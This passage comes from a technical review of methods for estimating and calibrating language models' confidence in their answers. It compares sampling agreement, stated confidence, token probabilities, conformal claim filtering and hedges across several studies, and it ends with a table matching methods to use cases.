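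*LUQ*, a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, also checks each sentence against the other samples, then averages the results into one uncertainty score for the whole answer. For Gemini Pro, an early Google model, this score correlated at −0.85 with the factual accuracy of its answers. An operator can use the average to help decide whether to release an answer, and the sentence scores to find which sentences to check.

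A sentence can contain several claims, so later methods often have a language model split the answer into separate statements first. Suppose a model writes a paragraph about the Tay, and the software counts how many of ten other samples support each claim:

| Claim | Support | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| It is the longest river in Scotland | 1.0 | Yes |
| It flows through Perth | 0.9 | Yes |
| It is about 120 miles long | 0.7 | Yes |
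| It rises on Ben Lui | 0.4 | Yes |
| It reaches the sea at Aberdeen | 0.3 | No |

The claim about Ben Lui has a low score because most samples don't mention the river's source, not because they disagree about it. *SelfCheckGPT* and *LUQ* reduce this problem by comparing only the probabilities that a sample supports or contradicts the claim, ignoring the probability that it does neither.

Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence in each claim. This takes one extra request instead of ten more answers and, for five claims, 50 comparisons. It also makes clear what each number refers to. But stated confidences cluster near the top of the scale for claims, as they do for short answers, so a cut-off may keep or remove nearly every claim.

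### Removing claims until the rest are safe

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies conformal prediction to the claims in an answer. It aims to drop claims so that, with a chosen probability, all the remaining ones are correct.

The operator again needs labelled examples, but with a label for every claim. For each labelled answer, the software finds the highest score among the wrong claims. In the paragraph about the Tay this is 0.3, so keeping only claims that score above 0.3 would make the paragraph entirely correct. An answer with no wrong claims gets 0. With 99 labelled answers and a 10% target, the software sorts these scores and uses the 90th smallest as the cut-off for new answers. By the same counting argument as before, there is at least a 90% chance that a new answer has no wrong claims left after filtering.

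This method also removes true details. If the cut-off is 0.7, a new paragraph with the same scores as the one about the Tay would keep only its first two claims, losing one false claim and two true ones. One answer in ten containing a badly wrong claim with a high support score is enough to raise the cut-off for all the others.

In the extreme case, the model repeats an error in every sample. If 10 or more of the 99 labelled answers contain such an error, with a score of 1, the cut-off is 1 and the software deletes every claim in every new answer. An empty answer contains no wrong claims, so the guarantee still holds. An operator should therefore always check how much text remains, as well as whether the system met its target.

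In tests on biographies, short factual questions and mathematics, Mohri and Hashimoto reached correctness levels of 80 to 90% while keeping most of the original output. The amount kept depends on how often a model is wrong and how well its scores separate wrong claims from right ones. A newer model that makes fewer errors than the ones they tested should lose less of its output, unless its remaining errors are mostly the kind it repeats.

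Labelling is the main practical obstacle. As Lee and colleagues point out, someone has to judge every claim in every labelled answer, so 99 biographies with 20 claims each require nearly 2,000 judgments. The method also treats claims as separable, which suits a list of facts better than an argument. If it removes one step of a calculation, the later steps may no longer make sense, even if each is correct.

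A system can delete a doubtful claim, make it vaguer or hedge it. Mohri and Hashimoto describe deletion as one way of making an answer less specific. A system could also replace "it rises on Ben Lui" with "it rises in the Highlands", which is more likely to be right and still informative. Hedging the original claim would keep the most detail, but the claim could still be wrong, so a guarantee that everything left is correct can't cover it. When nobody will check the text, as when a program acts on it, removing the claim is safer.

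## How the methods compare and which situation suits each

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, but several later comparisons found the reverse. Differences in the models and questions tested explain some of the conflict. Another cause is the text that the software puts before an answer when it reads the answer's token probabilities, which papers don't always report.

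### One answer after four different prompts

A token's probability depends on all the text before it, so the answer "the Tay" has no single token score. The software can read the score after either the bare question or the full prompt that produced the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang measured how much this choice matters.

They tested five open chat models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of questions, which makes 20 pairings. Each model gave a short answer and the probability that it was correct. The researchers then kept the answer, the stated probability and the right-or-wrong label fixed, and recomputed the answer's length-normalized likelihood with different texts placed before it. The table gives averages over the 20 pairings.

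| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" moved into the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original prompt, which also asks for a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.702. They ranked the answers better than token scores read after the bare question, but worse than token scores read after the original prompt, even though the answers were the same. Replacing the bare question with the original prompt raised the token scores' AUROC in all 20 pairings. In 8 of them, it also changed which method ranked the answers better, counting only changes too large to be sampling noise.

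The token score's average ECE was nearly the same after the bare question (0.309) and after the original prompt (0.308), but the score was underconfident in 18 of the 20 pairings after the bare question and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt. The better choice of text therefore depends on how often the model is right. The original prompt never gave better calibration where accuracy was below 50%, but it did in 8 of the 10 pairings where accuracy was higher.

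The likely reason is that probability is split among several wordings, as it was with "Canberra". After a bare question, a chat model tends to begin a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets little probability even if the model knows it. Telling the model to give only its guess removes most of the alternatives. Kim and Kang don't test this explanation directly, but their other results fit it. The instruction to answer briefly made the largest difference to ranking, and the request for a probability made almost none. When the models chose a letter from a list, where wording hardly matters, the effect nearly disappeared for four of the five models. The effect was at least as large as before in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

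The grading rule can also change the result. Requiring an exact match with the answer key lowered average accuracy, excluding the misconception questions, from 49% to 39%. With the bare question, this shifted the ECE comparison by 0.181 in favour of the token score, which was underconfident and therefore closer to the lower accuracy. With the original prompt, where both scores were already too high, the shift was only 0.005.

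Kim and Kang also reviewed 12 published comparisons, which used 15 scoring methods in total. Nine methods took the score from a prompt that doesn't ask for confidence, and six took it from one that does. Kim and Kang had to infer the type of prompt for four of the 15 because it wasn't stated in the paper.

Token scores ranked answers best when read in the prompt that produced the answer, so operators should read them there. They also need to refit any recalibration when they change the prompt. On scores from the bare question, a correction fitted on the original prompt gave a Brier score 0.124 higher than one fitted on the bare question. These results cover short English answers from models that didn't reason first.

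### Rating an answer from somewhere else

The same researchers tested stated confidence by writing an answer into the model's reply and letting the model add only the probability. They didn't tell it who had written the answer.

Wording affected confidence even between two correct answers. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the standard form got 0.114 more confidence on average than the first alternative listed. That gap was larger than the 0.074 between the standard form and a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The first alternative, though correct, got 0.019 less confidence than the wrong answer.

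Across all four question sets, the correct answer got more confidence than the plausible wrong one in about a third of the pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. These questions were hard; the models themselves had answered only about a quarter of them correctly. Confidence was low for obvious nonsense, averaging 0.183 for answers taken from unrelated questions.

When a model had got a question wrong, it also gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much confidence as it gave the correct answer. An operator who uses a model to rate answers from a database or another system should therefore use labelled answers from that source to set the confidence cut-off. Rewording the answers in a standard form first may also help.

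### Twenty-four methods that need only text

Wang and Zhang ran the broadest comparison of methods that work without token probabilities. They tested 24 methods on Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini, with 500 questions from each of four datasets. Three datasets have open-ended questions (trivia, questions that require combining facts, and conversational questions), and the fourth is the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Most methods that sample replies used five.

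The table shows averages over the models for some of the methods. To combine five replies, the software groups the answers by meaning, averages the stated confidences in each group and chooses the group with the highest average.

| Method | Open, AUROC | Open, ECE | Multiple choice, AUROC | Multiple choice, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hedge | 0.698 | 0.254 | 0.746 | 0.199 |
| One answer and number | 0.722 | 0.235 | 0.758 | 0.173 |
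| One reply with two guesses | 0.746 | 0.210 | 0.800 | 0.156 |
| One full distribution | 0.771 | 0.141 | 0.795 | 0.089 |
| Five hedges | 0.790 | 0.146 | 0.782 | 0.161 |
| Five answers and numbers | 0.808 | 0.121 | 0.809 | 0.110 |
| Five replies with two guesses | 0.820 | 0.119 | 0.848 | 0.106 |
| Five full distributions | 0.825 | 0.086 | 0.844 | 0.060 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 | 0.692 | 0.166 |
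| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 0.151 | – | – |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 | 0.765 | 0.099 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.127 | – | – |

On open questions, the 11 methods based only on agreement had AUROCs between 0.756 and 0.783. When each of the five replies also stated a confidence, AUROCs rose to between 0.790 and 0.825, with very little extra text. An operator who already samples several answers should therefore ask for a confidence in each one, as a single number or, better, a full distribution.

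The advantage of methods that combine stated confidences may shrink as the number of samples grows. In a further test on Qwen3 4B, agreement methods generally improved with more samples, while those that combine confidences fluctuated without steady gains.

When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in 2024, it asked several models to state a percentage confidence with each answer, and all of them overstated it. It also asked each question 100 times. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the share of replies that gave a particular answer roughly matched how often that answer was right. A hundred requests per question is far too many for most uses, but the result suggested that how often a model repeats an answer could be well calibrated even when its stated confidence was not.

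On average, a single full distribution did about as well as five samples without stated confidence, but the results differed greatly between models. The next table gives average AUROCs over the three open datasets.

| Model | One full distribution | Five full distributions | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.765 | 0.826 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.750 | 0.829 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.754 | 0.837 | 0.791 |
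| GPT-5 mini | 0.817 | 0.809 | 0.750 |

For GPT-5 mini, which reasons before it answers, a single reply giving a full distribution was as good as five and much better than agreement between samples. This result comes from one model, which made only about 30 mistakes on the conversational questions, so its figures there are uncertain. Operators of reasoning models still have reason to try a single full distribution before paying for repeated samples.

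Repeated sampling can also worsen good calibration. GPT-5 mini got about 95% of the conversational questions right, and the confidence it stated in a single answer had an ECE of 0.010. Combining five sampled answers raised the ECE to 0.108. When a model is nearly always right, an occasional stray answer lowers the combined confidence too much.

SteerConf had the highest average AUROC on open questions, but it had the same problem more severely. On the conversational questions, GPT-5 mini with SteerConf was right 96.4% of the time but had an ECE of 0.440. The very cautious prompt probably caused this, as Wang and Zhang suggest. DiNCo was more balanced, although Wang and Zhang tested a simplified version that gets all its candidate answers from one prompt.

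More elaborate methods gained little from their extra computation. A debate among ten copies of the model, half with assigned roles, reached an AUROC of 0.787, lower than that from using five stated numbers. Comparing chains of reasoning step by step reached only 0.698, probably because two sound chains can reach the same answer by different steps. Adding the model's verdict on its own answer to an agreement score gave 0.776, within the range for agreement alone.

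Wang and Zhang conclude that comparing answers by entailment works better than comparing their embeddings, but the evidence is mixed. Four entailment methods scored about 0.78, while semantic entropy, which also uses entailment, scored 0.761, below both methods that use only embeddings. Semantic entropy sorts answers into strict groups, and with only five samples this may lose more information than using entailment instead of embeddings adds.

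### When the options are known

The two best methods for ranking the multiple-choice answers were designed for that format. T3 (AUROC 0.858) has the model write an argument for every option, then read all the arguments and give its best guesses with probabilities. UF (AUROC 0.856) multiplies a measure of how much sampled answers agree by a measure of how strongly the model sticks to an option after UF replaces it with "all other options are wrong".

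T3 requires extra text and can also lower accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 66% of the questions right with T3 and about 80% with most other methods, perhaps because a persuasive argument for a wrong option changed its answer. Five full distributions were nearly as good as T3 at ranking, were much better calibrated and didn't lower accuracy, so they are the safer choice for most operators.

Semantic entropy did badly on TruthfulQA, scoring 0.692. Models often repeat the misconceptions in that dataset, so this result reflects the questions more than the format. Agreement did well on MMLU-Pro.

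### Why hedges came first in one study and last in another

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro. Each model wrote a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence number from 0 to 100, and hedged in words if it was unsure. The researchers took three scores from each reply: the stated number, the length-normalized likelihood, and the confidence that a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, inferred from the wording after software deleted the number. On average, the score based on wording was best for both calibration and ranking, about 10% better than the next best score.

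In Wang and Zhang's comparison, hedges came last among the word-based methods on both multiple-choice and open questions, so the type of question can't fully explain the result.

A better explanation is that the researchers read the hedges differently. Wang and Zhang used a fixed set of phrases, each with a fixed number. Tao and colleagues gave their judge the question and the whole reply, including the explanation. The judge could respond to a tentative argument as well as to the word "probably", and it may sometimes have detected a mistake. A good judge can therefore get more from the text than a phrase table can, but it no longer measures only the hedges.

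The mix of models also affects the score. Tao and colleagues point out that small models often ignored the instructions or expressed no doubt. The judge tended to treat such replies as uncertain, and most of them were wrong, so the score looked good even though the models hadn't expressed any doubt. The table shows AUROCs for some weak and strong models.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated number | Hedges |
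|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.526 | 0.763 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 26.3% | 0.495 | 0.760 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 0.599 | 0.755 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.6% | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 88.0% | 0.778 | 0.762 |

Among the 19 models that answered at least 75% of the questions correctly, the stated number had a higher AUROC than the hedges for 11, a lower one for 7, and the same one for GPT-4.1. The two are therefore about equally informative for a strong model.

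The headline result also leaves out repeated sampling. In a separate test on the Qwen3 family, agreement among ten samples from Qwen3 32B had an AUROC of 0.817 and an ECE of 0.082, compared with 0.705 and 0.218 for the same model's hedges. For Qwen3 0.6B, hedges had the higher AUROC, at 0.763 compared with 0.628 for agreement, again because of malformed replies.

The hedges' AUROC also varied by subject. Averaged over the 80 models, it was more than 10% higher in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology. A score tested on mathematics is therefore likely to do worse on legal questions.

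### Rewording the question

A model that can reliably answer a question should give the same answer however the user phrases it. Two of Wang and Zhang's 24 methods use this idea. The software writes four new versions of the question and compares the answers to all five versions. One of them, SPUQ, gives more weight to versions that stay close to the original.

On average, rewording the question was no better than repeating it verbatim. SPUQ's AUROC was 0.776, in the middle of the range for methods based on agreement. The exception was again GPT-5 mini, for which the two rewording methods were the best of the 11 based on agreement, at 0.769 and 0.758, perhaps because rewording changes a guess that the model would otherwise repeat.

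These tests measure whether rewording exposes errors. An operator may also want to know whether a score stays steady when a customer rephrases a question, but there is less evidence on this. The trivia test with two correct spellings suggests that stated confidence is sensitive even to small changes in the answer. The simplest check is to reword a few dozen questions from the task and see how many scores cross the cut-off.

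### Medical device reports and school answers

Many real tasks lack the single short answer that makes test questions convenient for research. *MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) uses reports of medical device problems from the US Food and Drug Administration. A model reads a report and chooses all the labels that apply from a list of 1,154, which covers what went wrong with the device and what happened to the patient. The average report has nearly nine labels, so an answer is usually partly right.

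The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (1 is perfect, 0 is random) for two open models that didn't reason before answering.

| Score | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Token entropy | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Token entropy times agreement | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each token it writes. It needs only one reply and was slightly better than agreement. Multiplying token entropy by agreement helped a little but took several times the computation. Stated confidence was useless. Agarwal and colleagues asked for the labels and the confidence in the same prompt, and they note that a separate request might have worked better. A single number is also a poor fit for an answer with nine parts.

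Models fine-tuned to write the labels had the most reliable token scores. Their median ratio was 0.57, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.63. An operator with thousands of labelled documents may therefore do better to fine-tune a small model than to prompt a large one.

Reasoning models were good at finding rare labels, but their token scores had a median ratio of only 0.21, and the ratio for GPT-OSS 120B was 0.05. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that reasoning models fail at estimating uncertainty in this task. Their experiments support that conclusion only for token scores, because they didn't test agreement or stated confidence on these models. One would expect weak token scores once the reasoning has already determined the answer. But in the 80-model comparison, the likelihood had the highest AUROC of the three scores for five of the eight Qwen3 models in thinking mode. That likelihood covered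 the written reply and not only the final letter, which may explain the difference.

Grading school work raises another problem, because some answers are ambiguous even to a teacher. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, had GPT-OSS 20B mark 4,562 pupils' answers to science questions as correct or incorrect. Its marks matched the human ones 70.4% of the time. After recalibration, the Brier scores were 0.186 for agreement, 0.194 for stated confidence and 0.218 for token probability.

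They then trained a classifier on all three scores plus the length of the answer and an estimate of its ambiguity. The software estimates ambiguity by grouping similar answers and measuring how mixed the human marks are within each group. If near-identical answers got different marks, a new answer like them is probably hard to grade. The classifier's Brier score was 0.138 with the ambiguity estimate and 0.172 without it. Leaving a teacher the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest to about 90%.

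This is the clearest evidence here for using information from outside the model, but it comes from one model and one dataset, and the classifier learned from about 450 answers that people had already marked. Cong and colleagues trained the classifier to predict whether the pupil was right, so some of its advantage may come from correcting the model's marks rather than judging them.

### Matching the method to the situation

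No method did best everywhere, so the table below suggests what to try first. Before relying on any method, an operator should check how well its score separates right answers from wrong ones and correct the score's scale, using at least 50 labelled answers from the real task, and more if the model is rarely wrong.

The evidence is strongest for short factual questions and multiple choice, which are the easiest to grade. It is thin for long text, where most tests used older models, and for languages with little training text. In the comparison of seven languages, calibration was best in English, but all seven are widely written, so the gap could be larger for less widely written languages. Comparing sampled answers by meaning also depends on a second model that understands the language.

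Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, are the least studied case. Wang and Zhang warn that methods built for single answers may not work for agents, because an agent can also misread a tool's output, lose track of the task or build on an earlier mistake. Confidence in the final message may not reflect any of these errors. An outside check, such as running the code, is more useful where one exists.

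| Situation | Try first | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed options | Token probability of the chosen letter, without reasoning; five full distributions if the provider hides probabilities | Strong: best calibrated of four scores in the seven-language study; ECE of 0.060 for five distributions in Wang and Zhang | Written reasoning makes the letter look certain |
| Short facts, with token access | Likelihood of a brief answer, read in the prompt that produced it | Good for small open models: AUROC of 0.757, against 0.702 for stated confidence | A change of prompt undoes the recalibration |
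| No token access | Five replies, each with a full distribution | Good: AUROC of 0.825, against at most 0.783 for agreement alone | Errors that the model repeats every time; confidence too low on easy questions |
| One call only | One full distribution over the likely answers | Good: AUROC of 0.771, against 0.722 for a single number | Does badly on long calculations |
| High stakes, with a budget | Agreement across models from different developers, an outside source, and a cut-off set on labelled answers | Moderate: gains on ten datasets, but small for one leading model | Models that share the same false belief; labels that go out of date |
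| Long text | Support for each claim among other samples, with doubtful claims flagged or removed | Thin: mostly older models | Loses true details and keeps repeated errors |
| Text for the public | A tested score, put into words next to the doubtful part | Moderate: one experiment with 301 people, using hedges that researchers chose | Readers understand the same hedge differently |
| Less-resourced languages | Agreement among samples, tested in that language | Thin: no direct test among these comparisons | Settings tuned in English don't carry over |
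| Code and agents | Running tests; comparing several attempts and checking where they differ | Thin: few methods tested on whole tasks | Early mistakes that the final answer hides |
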